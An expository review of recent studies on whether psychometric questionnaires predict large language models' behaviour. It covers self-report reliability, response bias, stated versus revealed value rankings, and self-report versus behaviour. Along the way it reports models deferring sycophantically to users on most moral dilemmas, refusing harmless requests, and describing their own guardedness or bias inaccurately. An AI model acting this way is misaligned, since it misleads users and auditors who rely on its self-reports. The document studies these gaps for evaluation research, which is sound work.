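*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, by Jana Jung and colleagues, compares 17 models' answers to established questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. The researchers measured reliability as the share of answers that stayed the same when they changed the test. Rewording the statements left most models about as consistent as 150 American participants who answered both versions. Ending the prompt with a question mark instead of a colon left at least 75% of most models' answers unchanged. Reversing the order of the answer options was much more disruptive. On the sexism questionnaire, only 19% of Qwen 2.5 7B's answers stayed the same. Jung and colleagues call the overall reliability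 moderate.

Scores on the sexism and racism questionnaires also correlated across models, as theory predicts, and the correlation of 0.47 was close to what studies of people find. Taken alone, the questionnaire results would suggest both reliability and convergent validity.

The comparison with behaviour used tasks that people give chatbots: writing reference letters for men and women, recommending neighbourhoods to white and Black users who were moving, and advising people facing moral dilemmas. Correlations between questionnaire scores and matching behaviour were weakly positive at best, and for sexism and racism they were negative. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, had a low sexism score but filled women's letters with words such as "warm", which reflect a stereotype that can hurt applicants for management jobs. Larger models within a family tended to score lower for racism but to differ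 more in what they recommended to white and Black users.

With only 16 models in this comparison, a correlation of −0.3 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.7 to 0.2. The negative signs could therefore be due to chance, but a strong positive relationship is unlikely. The mismatch may also arise because companies train models to reject openly prejudiced statements like those in the questionnaires, whereas a reference letter can contain a stereotype without any statement that would trigger that training.

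### Consistent answers without a trait

A model can also produce reliable scores by paying more attention to the answer scale than to the statements. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, separated the two influences by using statements that point in opposite directions. Agreement with the forward item "I worry about things" indicates neuroticism, while agreement with the reverse item "I keep my cool" indicates the opposite. On a five-point scale with a midpoint of 3,

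trait = 3 + (forward mean − reverse mean) / 2

bias = (forward mean + reverse mean) / 2 − 3

A model that answers 4 to every item has a neutral trait score of 3 and a bias of +1. On a questionnaire with only forward items, the same model would consistently appear neurotic.

If subjects differ mainly in the trait, those with high means on forward-keyed items will have low means on reverse-keyed items, so the two means correlate negatively. If subjects differ mainly in bias, the correlation is positive. For neuroticism, the correlation was −0.82 among 20,993 people and +0.68 among 56 models. When trait and bias are independent and random errors have averaged out, the correlation equals twice the bias share of the variance minus 1, so 0.68 implies that bias accounts for 84% of the variance. Across the Big Five, Meyer and colleagues estimated this share at 81–90% for models and 9–16% for people.

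These figures describe mostly small models. Forty-six of the 56 were open models with at most 70 billion parameters, and five of the 56 gave the same number for every item. The ten proprietary models had less bias, though still more than the average person. The results don't contradict Serapio-García and colleagues, who compared personas within one model, because a persona can change the trait score even if bias explains most of the differences between models.

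### A questionnaire written for models

All of these studies used questionnaires designed for people. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) argue in *Personality Without Persons?* that human personality frameworks give misleading descriptions of models and that models need their own. The Big Five summarize how people differ. Talkative people also tend to be cheerful and to enjoy company, so psychologists group these qualities as extraversion, but they may not go together in a model. A model could accurately report how often it refuses requests even if its extraversion score is meaningless. On this view, self-reports may predict behaviour well if the questions are about things models do.

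Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested this possibility. He wrote 300 items about behaviour that researchers had seen vary between models, such as refusing harmless requests, hedging and agreeing with users too readily. Of these, 240 were statements to rate from 1 to 5, such as "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for." About half of the statements were reverse-scored. The other 60 items described a scenario and offered four possible responses. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times at a temperature of 1, each time in a new conversation.

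Contreras then used factor analysis, which looks for groups of items whose scores rise and fall together, here mainly across models. He kept 100 of the direct items, in five groups:

- *Responsiveness*: adapting to the user, structuring answers and showing engagement.
- *Deference*: keeping to the task and withholding judgement.
- *Guardedness*: refusing ambiguous requests and showing caution.
- *Boldness*: being original, confident and opinionated.
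- *Verbosity*: adding disclaimers, preambles and offers of more help.

Alpha was at least 0.93 for every factor. Scores from the first 15 runs correlated with scores from the last 15 at 0.965 or above, and both halves produced nearly the same factors. It is less certain that the factors would hold for other models, since 25 models are very few for an analysis of 240 items, and the verbosity factor changed considerably without OpenAI's four models.

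To measure behaviour, Contreras wrote 20 ordinary user requests, four per factor, and collected five responses to each from every model, or 2,500 in all. One was for restaurant recommendations, which a model can give with or without strong opinions. A group of 151 people rated 300 of the responses on all five factors, giving 906 ratings in total. Three AI judges, one each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, each scored every response except those from its own developer's models.

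### How high the correlations could have been

Self-reports correlated with human ratings at 0.09 on average across the five factors (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.18). Human and AI raters agreed with each other at 0.51.

The human ratings contained a lot of noise. Contreras estimated their reliability by repeatedly splitting each model's ratings into random halves, and got values between 0.31 and 0.62. By the attenuation formula, the ceiling on a correlation is the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. For guardedness, the self-reports' stability across runs was 0.975 and the human ratings' reliability 0.62:

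√(0.975 × 0.62) = 0.78

The observed correlation of −0.14, divided by 0.78, gives a corrected correlation of −0.18. The table repeats the calculation for each factor.

| | Reliability of human ratings | Ceiling | Self-report and people | Corrected | Self-report and AI judges | People and AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | 0.31 | 0.55 | −0.10 | −0.18 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
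| Guardedness | 0.62 | 0.78 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.14 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.53 |

The ceilings average about 0.65, seven times the observed 0.09, so noisy ratings cannot explain the low average. The choice of traits cannot explain it either, at least in the simple form of the objection, because these items describe observable things that models do.

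Self-ratings and human ratings differed widely for some models. Claude Opus 4.6 rated itself about two standard deviations less guarded than average, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Llama 4 Maverick also rated itself slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it almost two standard deviations more guarded than average.

With only 25 models, the separate results are much less certain than the average. The confidence interval for responsiveness reaches 0.46, or 0.68 after correction, so a substantial relationship remains possible. For guardedness, the upper limit is only 0.16, or 0.21 after correction, but this result may depend on the requests, most of which gave models little reason to be cautious. On the four requests aimed at guardedness, the correlation was 0.35, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.62. The 25 models are also not fully independent, since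 some share a developer, training data and methods.

An earlier version of the paper reported a positive correlation for guardedness. The correlation disappeared when Contreras corrected the scoring, which had averaged items that pointed in opposite directions.

### Verbosity and the effect of the format

Verbosity is a partial exception. Its correlation with human ratings is 0.40, or 0.71 when corrected for the ceiling, which would count as strong agreement. When Contreras analysed each request separately, the correlation was positive for 13 of the 20 requests and averaged 0.22. Verbosity was the only factor with a correlation clearly above zero in that analysis.

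Models may describe their verbosity more accurately than their guardedness because verbosity is easy to observe and carries little moral weight. People's self-ratings also agree best with observers' ratings on visible traits that are neither very good nor very bad. Guardedness is visible too, but training may teach models to describe themselves as suitably careful regardless of how they behave.

The exception is still uncertain. The overall confidence interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70, and Contreras estimates that confirming a true correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models. Self-reported verbosity correlated with the models' word count at only 0.12, while people's ratings correlated with it at 0.44. If the self-reports track anything, they probably track unrequested extras, such as offers of further help (0.35), more than length. The verbosity scale also has few reversed items, so a general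 habit of agreeing could affect its scores.

The scenario items reveal a problem with the questionnaire. For each of 12 tendencies, such as hedging, Contreras compared models' scores on direct statements with their scores on scenarios about the same tendency. The average correlation was −0.07. Models that agreed that they hedge were no more likely than others to choose the hedging response in a concrete case.

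This complicates the ceiling calculation, which uses a reliability of at least 0.965 for the self-reports. That figure measures agreement between repeated runs of identical items. If the two formats are meant to be interchangeable, the relevant reliability is close to zero, and self-reports in one format could hardly predict anything outside it. The low correlation with behaviour may then reflect a general failure of answers to carry over between formats as much as poor self-knowledge. Contreras did not test reworded versions of the direct statements, which would have shown how small a change can reorder the models.

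### When AI judges agree with self-reports

Models' self-reported responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with the AI judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with human ratings. A researcher who had used only AI judges, which are much cheaper, would have concluded that models describe their responsiveness fairly accurately.

One possible cause is method variance shared by models and AI judges, because developers train both to produce and prefer a certain kind of helpful answer. A model that has learned this standard thoroughly may describe itself as meeting it and also write answers that AI judges rate as helpful, even when people don't find them especially responsive. Averaging several AI judges, the usual safeguard, would not help because it cancels only the errors on which the judges differ.

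Length and formatting do not seem to explain the correlation between self-reports and AI judges' ratings, which rose to 0.67 when Contreras held response length, formatting and exclamation marks constant. Length clearly did affect the judges' ratings of verbosity, which correlated with word count at 0.87, about twice the figure for human raters.

The evidence for a shared bias is nevertheless weak. The difference between 0.53 and 0.18 has a p-value of 0.04, but Contreras made the comparison for only one of five factors, and the difference would not be significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. Part of the difference also comes from noise, because people rated 300 responses and the judges rated all 2,500. Correcting for this noise and for the small error in the self-reports raises 0.18 to 0.26.

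Contreras also checked whether a single quality could explain all three sets of scores. If it did, and its correlations with self-reports, AI ratings and human ratings were a, b and c, then self-reports and human ratings would correlate at a × c. The other two correlations would be a × b and b × c, and their product cannot exceed a × c when none of the three values is negative. The correlation between self-reports and human ratings should therefore be at least 0.53 × 0.59, or about 0.31. The observed correlation is 0.18, but the confidence interval for the shortfall includes zero, so a single quality could still explain the scores.

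### From style to decisions

Most of Contreras's factors concern style, so the correlation of 0.09 does not measure how well a model can describe its attitude to risk or its preferred decision theory. The human ratings were unreliable partly because whether an answer is responsive or bold depends on the rater's taste. A researcher can record a model's choice between $50 and a coin flip without a rater, and can raise the ceiling far above 0.78 by counting such choices over thousands of runs and many gambles.

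Models may also have a better basis for describing their decisions. A model that follows an explicit rule, such as maximizing expected value, could state that rule, whereas no similar rule determines how many disclaimers it adds. When researchers trained Kimi to defect in twin prisoner's dilemmas, its stated views on decision theory shifted in the same direction. None of the personality studies provides comparable evidence that changing a model's behaviour changes its self-report. Questions about a particular decision may also predict behaviour better than questions about a general trait.

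An alpha of 0.93 and near-perfect agreement between runs occurred alongside almost no relationship to behaviour, so similar figures for a risk questionnaire would not show that it predicts choices. Response bias also matters for decisions, because 24 of the 29 measures that Meyer and colleagues analysed, including gambling tasks, came from Frey and colleagues' battery on risk preference. The apparent reliability of models' answers depended almost entirely on the share of items for which the trait and the bias favoured opposite answers. Gambling tasks therefore need balanced labels, for example through swapping the options, as Buchanan and Foster did.

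AI judges are less of a problem when the decision is a recorded choice than when a researcher has to interpret an agent's long record of actions, for example to decide whether it took an unreasonable risk. For such records, people would need to rate a sample of the same records, with enough ratings per model to estimate the ratings' reliability, before the AI judges' agreement with the model's self-description could count as evidence of validity.

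## Stated intentions compared with behaviour, in one conversation and in two

Models' self-reports may have predicted so little in the personality studies because most of the questions concerned broad tendencies, and because the models usually answered them in a different conversation from the one in which they acted. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) varied both factors. They gave 11 models a Big Five questionnaire and questions about particular acts, and compared the answers with the models' behaviour in the same conversation and in a new one.

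### Asking about one act in one context

The specific questions follow the theory of planned behaviour, which the psychologist Icek Ajzen developed to better predict what people do. According to the theory, the most direct predictor of an act is the person's intention to do it. That intention depends on the person's attitude (whether the act seems good or bad), subjective norm (whether other people seem to expect it) and perceived behavioural control (how easy or difficult it seems).

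A question that follows the theory specifies an action, its target, a context and a time. For example, a model rates from 1 to 7 how far it intends to follow "a loss-averse strategy" in a particular card game over the next 20 rounds. For a Big Five item, by contrast, the model reports only whether it worries a lot.

A question about a specific situation should predict the choice made there better than a question about the general disposition. In the earlier invented example, the general disposition accounted for 0.2 of the variance in a single choice, so even a perfect measure of it would correlate with that choice at only √0.2, or 0.45. A perfect answer about the specific situation would also cover the 0.5 of the variance that depended on the situation, and so would correlate at √0.7, or 0.84. However, that answer may not help to predict choices in any other situation.

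The theory of planned behaviour predicts people's behaviour fairly well. Armitage and Conner (2001), in *Efficacy of the Theory of Planned Behaviour*, reviewed 185 tests of it and found an average correlation of 0.47 between intention and later behaviour. A later review, *The theory of planned behaviour and discrete food choices*, found 0.45. Intention and perceived control together explained 31% of the variance in behaviour when people reported their own, but only about 20% when researchers observed it or took it from records.

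### Four tasks, each with two policies

Kocielnik and colleagues chose four tasks and wrote questions about two policies for each:

- *Risk-taking.* In a version of the Columbia Card Task, the model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over in each round. The policies are loss-averse and gain-seeking.
- *Sycophancy.* The model answers 52 moral dilemmas, then answers them again after the user has suggested the opposite answer. The policies are independent judgement and deferring to the user when uncertain.
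- *Honesty.* The model answers 30 factual questions and states its confidence, then sees each answer again and restates its confidence. The policies are to report calibrated confidence and to keep confidence stable.
- *Implicit association.* The model assigns words such as "peace" and "violence" to one of two groups, such as "Black" and "White". The policies are unbiased sorting and fast, intuitive sorting.

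The researchers ran each model under 27 combinations of system prompt, temperature and random seed, which gave about 54 observations per model and task across two policies. They scored how closely the model's behaviour matched the policy it was asked about, then correlated this score with the model's ratings of the policy. They never told the model to act consistently with its answers.

### Results within one conversation

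When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, the correlation between stated intentions and behaviour averaged 0.40 across the first three tasks. Kocielnik and colleagues compare this with a range of about 0.25 to 0.50 in humans. The strongest correlation was 0.67 for honesty, 0.47 for sycophancy and 0.22 for the card game. For each of these tasks, the strongest correlation between a Big Five trait and behaviour was only 0.06 or 0.07.

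The correlations behind this average differ widely between models. Of the 64 correlations the paper reports for these three tasks, 33 are significantly positive and nine are significantly negative, whereas chance would produce one or two of each. Claude Haiku 4.5's correlations are all between 0.69 and 0.97, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's are −0.73 for both honesty measures, meaning it acted less in line with the policies it rated more highly.

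Most of the correlations also come from a large difference between the two policies. For honesty and sycophancy, the observations form two separate clusters, one for each policy, with little sign that small differences in rating go with small differences in behaviour. Only the card game shows a gradual relationship. The researchers also correlated the difference between a model's ratings of the two policies, under the same settings, with the difference in its behaviour. The correlation was 0.46 for the card game and −0.02 for sycophancy. This check doesn't suit honesty, because its two policies are not opposites. The card game therefore gives the best evidence that stated intentions track behaviour in detail, even though its headline result is the weakest.

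The comparison with the Big Five is also uneven. A model answered questions about two contrasting policies but only one personality questionnaire, so its Big Five scores could vary only with the sampling settings and three short system prompts. When the researchers repeated the questionnaire under the same settings in another conversation, the two sets of scores correlated at only 0.01 to 0.10, depending on the trait. The variation was therefore almost entirely noise, and the scores could hardly predict anything. Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge that the design favours the specific questions, and say this is deliberate because they are testing specificity.

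Personas provide a better comparison because they made the openness scores repeatable, at 0.61. With personas, openness correlated with risk-taking in the card game at 0.21, while stated intention correlated with it at 0.13. The specific questions still did much better on honesty and sycophancy.

### The reversed sign on implicit association

On the implicit association task, the correlation was −0.59. Kocielnik and colleagues interpret this as a sign that models that state a stronger intention to avoid bias then show more of it. They call the result theoretically expected, because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show it more strongly.

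Of the 41 significant correlations that the paper counts as agreeing with theory, eight are negative correlations from this task. Counting them is too generous to the theory. By the paper's own account, explicit and implicit measures in people usually correlate at about 0.15 to 0.25, and the correlation is only occasionally negative. The paper also describes the task as a negative control, where the theory should not predict behaviour because people don't fully control their automatic associations. That implies a correlation near zero. If a researcher would accept zero, a weak positive value or a strong negative one, the result is at most weak evidence for the theory.

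The strong negative correlation may have a simpler explanation in the scoring. Suppose a model rates its intention to sort without bias at 6 and its intention to sort intuitively at 3, then gives equally stereotyped answers in both cases. Its answers fit the unbiased policy badly and the intuitive policy well, so the higher rating goes with the worse fit. This makes the correlation strongly negative even though the stated intention had no effect on the bias. In the reported data, ratings likewise differed greatly between the policies while behaviour hardly changed. The correlation between differences in ratings and differences in the raw bias score was only 0.16.

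The finding is still useful for auditing models. It shows that many models endorse unbiased sorting and then produce stereotyped answers, but it does not show that the endorsement makes the answers worse.

### Results in separate conversations

For the second condition, Kocielnik and colleagues kept the system prompt and sampling settings the same but gave the task in a new conversation, where the model could not see its questionnaire answers. They also correlated each measure with itself across the two conditions, to see whether the ratings and the behaviour were consistent. The table shows the results.

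| | Ratings and behaviour, one conversation | Ratings and behaviour, separate conversations | Ratings repeated | Behaviour repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Implicit association | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

The link for sycophancy disappeared, while most of the link for honesty remained. The fall in the card-game correlation could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval for the fall (−0.06 to 0.26) includes zero. Noise may also explain why both card-game correlations are low. With repeatabilities of 0.23 and 0.41, the attenuation formula puts the highest correlation one could expect to observe at about 0.31, so an observed 0.12 would correspond to roughly 0.39 without the noise.

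Much of the result for honesty comes from three models. In separate conversations, Llama 3.3 70B had a correlation of 0.97, Qwen3 235B 0.95 and Claude Haiku 4.5 0.86. Seven of the other eight models had correlations of 0.15 or less. The three high values may partly reflect a fixed preference. If a model always rates calibrated confidence above stable confidence and always scores better on the calibration measure, it will show a strong correlation regardless of how its ratings vary in other ways.

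When the researchers pooled the tasks, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B still had a clearly positive correlation in separate conversations. Haiku's fell from 0.75 in one conversation to 0.65 in two, and Llama's rose from 0.38 to 0.66. The other nine models' correlations were near zero or negative. These pooled figures are hard to interpret because they include implicit association with its negative sign. Qwen3 235B's pooled correlation is −0.14, although its correlation for honesty is 0.95, so the pooled figure is a poor guide to which of its self-reports to trust.

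### A common cause, or text in the context window

Ratings and behaviour can agree within one conversation for two reasons. Training may have given the model a tendency that shapes both, which Kocielnik and colleagues call common-cause coupling. This coupling should persist when the task moves to a new conversation. Alternatively, the questionnaire may influence the behaviour directly because it is still in the context window, the text the model uses to produce its next answer. This is context priming, and it should stop when the questionnaire is removed.

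For sycophancy, the link between ratings and behaviour was lost across conversations mainly because the behaviour changed, not because the questionnaire was unstable. The ratings repeated fairly well from one conversation to the next (0.59), while the behaviour on average did not (−0.02).

On average, models deferred to the user on almost none of the dilemmas after questions about independent judgement, on 43% after questions about deferring, and on 55% with no questionnaire in the conversation. The table shows how priming can produce a correlation. It combines these rates with assumed ratings by the model of 6 for its intention to judge independently and 4 for its intention to defer.

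| | Questions about independence | Questions about deferring |
|---|---|---|
| Stated intention (invented) | 6 | 4 |
| Deferral in the same conversation | 0% | 43% |
| Fit with the policy | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| Deferral in a new conversation | 55% | 55% |
| Fit with the policy | 0.45 | 0.55 |

In the same conversation, the higher rating goes with the better fit, so the correlation is positive. In a new conversation, the model behaves the same way whichever policy the questionnaire covered, and the higher rating goes with the slightly worse fit, so the correlation is negative. If the model deferred on 45% of dilemmas instead of 55%, the correlation would be positive again. An average correlation near zero across models may therefore combine strong positive and negative correlations.

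The figure of −0.02 for repeated behaviour is certainly an average of this kind. Qwen3 235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 scored −0.96, −0.90 and −0.89. They hardly ever deferred after the questionnaire but deferred on most dilemmas without it. The other models must have averaged roughly 0.5 to 0.6 to bring the overall average close to zero. Priming was very strong in some models, while others behaved much more consistently.

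The card game also shows priming. Models turned over an average of 8.9 cards without a questionnaire, 8.1 after questions about a loss-averse strategy and 18.9 after questions about a gain-seeking one. The Big Five questionnaire mentions neither cards nor users' opinions, but even it raised the average to 13.2 cards and lowered deferral to users from 55% to 17%. Questions can affect people in the same way, as when people become more likely to vote after researchers ask whether they intend to.

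These comparisons cannot separate the effect of the questions from the effect of the model's own answers, because both are in the conversation. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, isolated the effect of the answers in 22 open models. He asked pairs of yes-or-no questions about the same thing, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is physically demanding. He set the model's first answer to "Yes" or "No", kept everything else the same, and measured how much this changed the probability of "Yes" on the second question.

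The first answer alone shifted the second. Armstrong traced the effect to a single pattern in each model's internal activity, and removing that pattern left at most 17% of the effect. This is strong causal evidence that a model's own words can influence its later answers. For some pairs of questions, however, a first "Yes" made a second "Yes" less likely, and in one small Qwen model, changing the system prompt reversed the direction of the effect for most pairs. Priming therefore doesn't always make a model look consistent, which might help to explain negative correlations like those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The experiment covered short verbal answers in models of up to about 73 billion parameters, so it doesn't show how strongly an answer affects what a model does in a long task.

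Evidence that stated intentions and behaviour have a common cause is harder to obtain. A correlation that persists across separate conversations is compatible with a common cause, but so is a fixed gap, as on the implicit association task, where a model always endorses one policy and always follows the other. A more direct test is to change the suspected cause and see whether both measures change. The Kimi experiment did this by training the model to defect, which also shifted its stated views on decision theory.

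### Personas steady the words but not the link

The 27 settings differ only in technical details and short system prompts, so they may not give a model a stable identity that would shape both its ratings and its behaviour. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 30 personas, such as a former Olympic discus thrower and a set designer for television shows.

The personas made self-reports more repeatable. The correlation between ratings in the two conditions rose from 0.53 to 0.67 for intention and from 0.62 to 0.76 for attitude. But the link between ratings and behaviour in separate conversations did not recover. It went from −0.07 to 0.09 for sycophancy, from 0.12 to 0.10 for the card game and from 0.53 to 0.38 for honesty. Every model that had lacked a clearly positive pooled link still lacked one.

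A company that gives a chatbot a character should not assume that the character's stated intentions will match its choices. The result is less informative about personas in general, because few of these 30 are obviously relevant to the tasks. Being a discus thrower, for example, does not imply deferring to others on moral questions. A persona described as stubborn or easily led might change both the ratings and the behaviour, as personas with stated trait levels did when Serapio-García and colleagues compared questionnaires with social media posts. The prompt would then have caused both changes, and the correlation would show only that the model can follow the prompt.

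### Separate conversations, and separate models

Kocielnik and colleagues recommend that researchers who want to predict behaviour in use should collect self-reports and behaviour in separate conversations. Otherwise the questionnaire becomes part of the situation the model is responding to. A safety audit that asked about independent judgement and then tested for sycophancy in the same conversation would find almost none, although the same models gave in on more than half the dilemmas when they were not asked those questions first. Putting the task first would not solve the problem, because the model could then base its self-report on the choices it had just made. Using separate conversations costs little, since the whole experiment took about 103,000 calls to the models and cost about $200.

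Measuring stated intentions and behaviour in a single conversation is appropriate when the model will also state its intentions before acting in real use, as when an agent writes a plan and keeps it in its context window. A company would then want to know how well the agent follows its plan, and the results suggest that asking for a statement of intent can improve behaviour. Such a test measures the statement's effect on behaviour, which may be large even if the model has no matching tendency in other conversations.

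Even with separate conversations, the correlations only describe how ratings and behaviour vary together within one model when its policy or sampling settings change, so they aren't evidence about differences between models. Suppose model A rates its intention to seek gains between 5 and 6 and turns over 8 to 10 cards, while model B rates it between 2 and 3 and turns over 16 to 18. Ratings and cards turned over can have a perfect positive correlation within each model, yet model A, which has the higher ratings, takes less risk. The human correlation of 0.47 mostly concerns differences between people, so it isn't directly comparable with the models' 0.40.

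Kocielnik and colleagues also suggest that self-reports can help to choose between models, but they have little evidence for this. When intention and behaviour were measured in the same conversation, they were significantly related across the 11 models only in the card game. Neuroticism, a broad trait, was also related to lower risk-taking in that game, though this was one of eight trait-and-task pairs. In separate conversations, the researchers could hardly have found a relationship for three of the tasks. The policies in those tasks are opposites, so a model whose behaviour fits one at 0.3 fits the other at about 0.7. Every model therefore averages about 0.5 whatever it does, and the reported slopes are 0.00. The researchers could instead compare each model's average intention to seek gains with its average number of cards.

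Studies designed to compare models offer little support for using self-reports to predict behaviour. Contreras found almost no relationship between self-reports and human ratings, even with questions written for models. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) tested 25 models and turned the questionnaire's own statements into scenarios, so that the behaviour matched the questions more closely. Some of these scenarios have one course of action that nearly everyone considers right, whatever their general preference, so a mismatch between self-report and behaviour is not always a failure of self-knowledge. Even so, the models' self-reports often failed to predict how they ranked on behaviour within each of the four traits tested.

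## Stated preferences compared with choices and with tasks performed

Economists distinguish stated preferences from revealed preferences. A stated preference is an answer to a question, such as how much someone would pay for a quieter street. Economists infer a revealed preference from a choice with real consequences, such as which flat the person rents and at what price. The two often differ, partly because people describe their ideals or try to make a good impression when they answer. Researchers have looked for the same gap in language models, and its size depends heavily on the form of the questions, especially on whether the model may decline to choose.

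### General principles and concrete scenarios

In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked models 23 two-option questions about general principles, each in 11 wordings, and 124 questions about concrete scenarios. The topics included moral dilemmas, risk and fairness. Their main measure, absolute deviation, is the difference between how often a model endorses a principle and how often its scenario choices fit that principle. In their example, a model endorses a principle in 9 of 11 wordings (82%) but follows it in only 5 of 10 scenarios (50%), so the deviation is 0.32.

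The average deviation was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. These values are large, since a model that endorsed each principle in 10 of 11 wordings and then chose at random in the scenarios would have a deviation of about 0.41.

However, some of the deviation comes from scenarios that don't test the stated principle. GPT-4.1 agreed that it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. It then chose to make a car swerve into one person to save five, but not into two people. Gu and colleagues count the second choice as a deviation, although the general question did not mention sacrificing two lives. Another general question is whether people put looks before money when they choose a partner, which is about human behaviour, not the model's own preference. In a third case, a model that rejects gender stereotypes has to complete a sentence about a nurse with either "she" or "he".

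Gu and colleagues also report the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It averaged 0.70 for GPT-4.1 and 0.42 for Gemini, which they interpret as a deeper change in GPT-4.1's internal reasoning. But they calculate the divergence from the same counts of answers, so it gives no further evidence about what happens inside the model. The divergence is also very sensitive to zeros. The largest value they report, 3.000, equals the base-10 logarithm of 1/0.001, where 0.001 is the constant they add to avoid dividing by zero, so a constant of 0.0001 would have made it 4.

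The comparison had to leave out a third model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because it gave neutral answers to 84% of the general questions on average, even though the prompts told it to pick one of two options. It did choose an option in the scenarios.

### Allowing models not to choose

Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested how much such neutral answers matter. They used 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity, which an earlier benchmark had drawn from principles published by Anthropic and OpenAI. To get a stated ranking of these values, they asked 24 models which value in each pair should generally take priority. To get a revealed ranking, they had the models choose between two actions in 3,000 written dilemmas, in roles such as an AI system monitoring a clinical trial.

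Each action in a dilemma supports certain values. When a model chooses an action, the choice counts as a win for the values that action supports and a loss for those the other action supports. The researchers used these results to calculate Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players, and then ranked the values from 1 to 16. They compared the two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the orders match and −1 if they are reversed.

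In the forced version of each test, the model had to pick a side. In the expanded version, it could also answer that the options were equal or that it depended. The researchers left these neutral answers out of the rankings. That gives four possible combinations, of which they tested three:

| | Scenarios: forced choice | Scenarios: neutral answers allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Stated comparisons: forced choice | Varies widely between models; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B | Not tested |
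| Stated comparisons: neutral answers allowed | Higher across models; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B | Near zero or negative for many models |

With only 16 values, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.3 to 0.6 for a correlation of 0.2, and from about 0.3 to 0.9 for a correlation of 0.7. The rise across many models is therefore better evidence than the rise in Llama alone. If the forced condition kept the earlier benchmark's wording, part of the rise could also come from the researchers' new questions.

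They attribute the rise to the removal of weak preferences. When a model can say that two values are equal, only its stronger preferences count towards the stated ranking, and these are the most likely to show in its choices. In this condition, more capable models also tended to have higher correlations between statements and choices. The rank correlation with capability was 0.58 across 16 models, compared with −0.20 when both tests forced a choice.

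Neutral answers in the scenarios had the opposite effect because some models hardly ever chose a side. Versions of Mistral 3 8B were neutral in nearly all the dilemmas, and Gemma 3 4B answered "equal" in about 70%. The revealed ranking then depended on the few remaining dilemmas, which may have been unusual. The same problem can affect stated rankings, where the rate of neutral answers ranged from 48% to 100%. A model that is neutral on about 95% of the 120 pairs of values decides only about six pairs, but putting 16 values in a single order requires at least 15.

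### How near-ties produce a false ranking

Suppose a model strongly prefers truthfulness to privacy, justice and care, but is almost indifferent between those three. In abstract comparisons, it chooses privacy over justice, justice over care, and privacy over care, each with a probability of 51%. The wording of the scenarios lowers each probability to 49%. At temperature 0, which Mahajan and colleagues used, each slight lean looks like a firm preference. The table shows the resulting ranks, with tied values given the average of their ranks.

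| | Stated, forced | Stated, "equal" allowed | Scenarios, forced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Privacy | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Justice | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Care | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Correlation with scenarios | 0.20 | 0.77 | |

The forced answers suggest that the model's stated preferences don't match its behavior, although its only strong preference is the same in both tests. This mismatch is the worst that the near-ties in the stated comparisons could have produced. If they had been resolved at random, the correlation between the two tests would have been between 0.20 and 1, with an average of 0.60.

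If the model could also answer "equal" in the scenarios and the researchers kept the ties, the two rankings would be identical and the correlation would be 1, so neutral answers don't have to eliminate the correlation. Mahajan and colleagues drop neutral answers because widespread ties would prevent a full ranking, but they conclude that future measures should model neutrality instead of discarding it.

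### Whether neutral answers mean indifference

A neutral answer can be misleading. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of models' taste in films, defends forced choice on the grounds that companies train models to avoid explicit value judgements. On this view, a model may have a preference that it states only when forced to choose. Claude's behaviour in Gu and colleagues' study fits this explanation, but it also fits the simpler one that general questions leave out details the model needs.

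Models can also fail to use a neutral option when they should. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026), two models had to compare bundles of options using a list of preferences that did not settle which bundle was better. They almost never gave the correct answer, "can't decide", although they correctly answered every matching question in which the list did settle it. A low rate of neutral answers is therefore weak evidence that a model has firm preferences.

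The effect of a neutral option also varies by topic. In *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026), adding a "Skip" option to tests of social bias rarely changed models' preferences by more than five percentage points. Near-ties may be less common in these tests than among 16 values that all sound desirable.

### Giving a model its own ranking

Mahajan and colleagues also tried to close the gap by putting each model's stated ranking in its system prompt. The prompt told the model to find the highest-ranked value behind each action and choose the action whose value ranked higher. A few small models, including Ministral 3B and Gemma 3 4B, improved slightly, but the correlation fell for many others, and the Claude models consistently did worse. The researchers cite earlier work by Liu and colleagues, in which similar prompts improved agreement by about 23% with three values but only about 4% with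 six.

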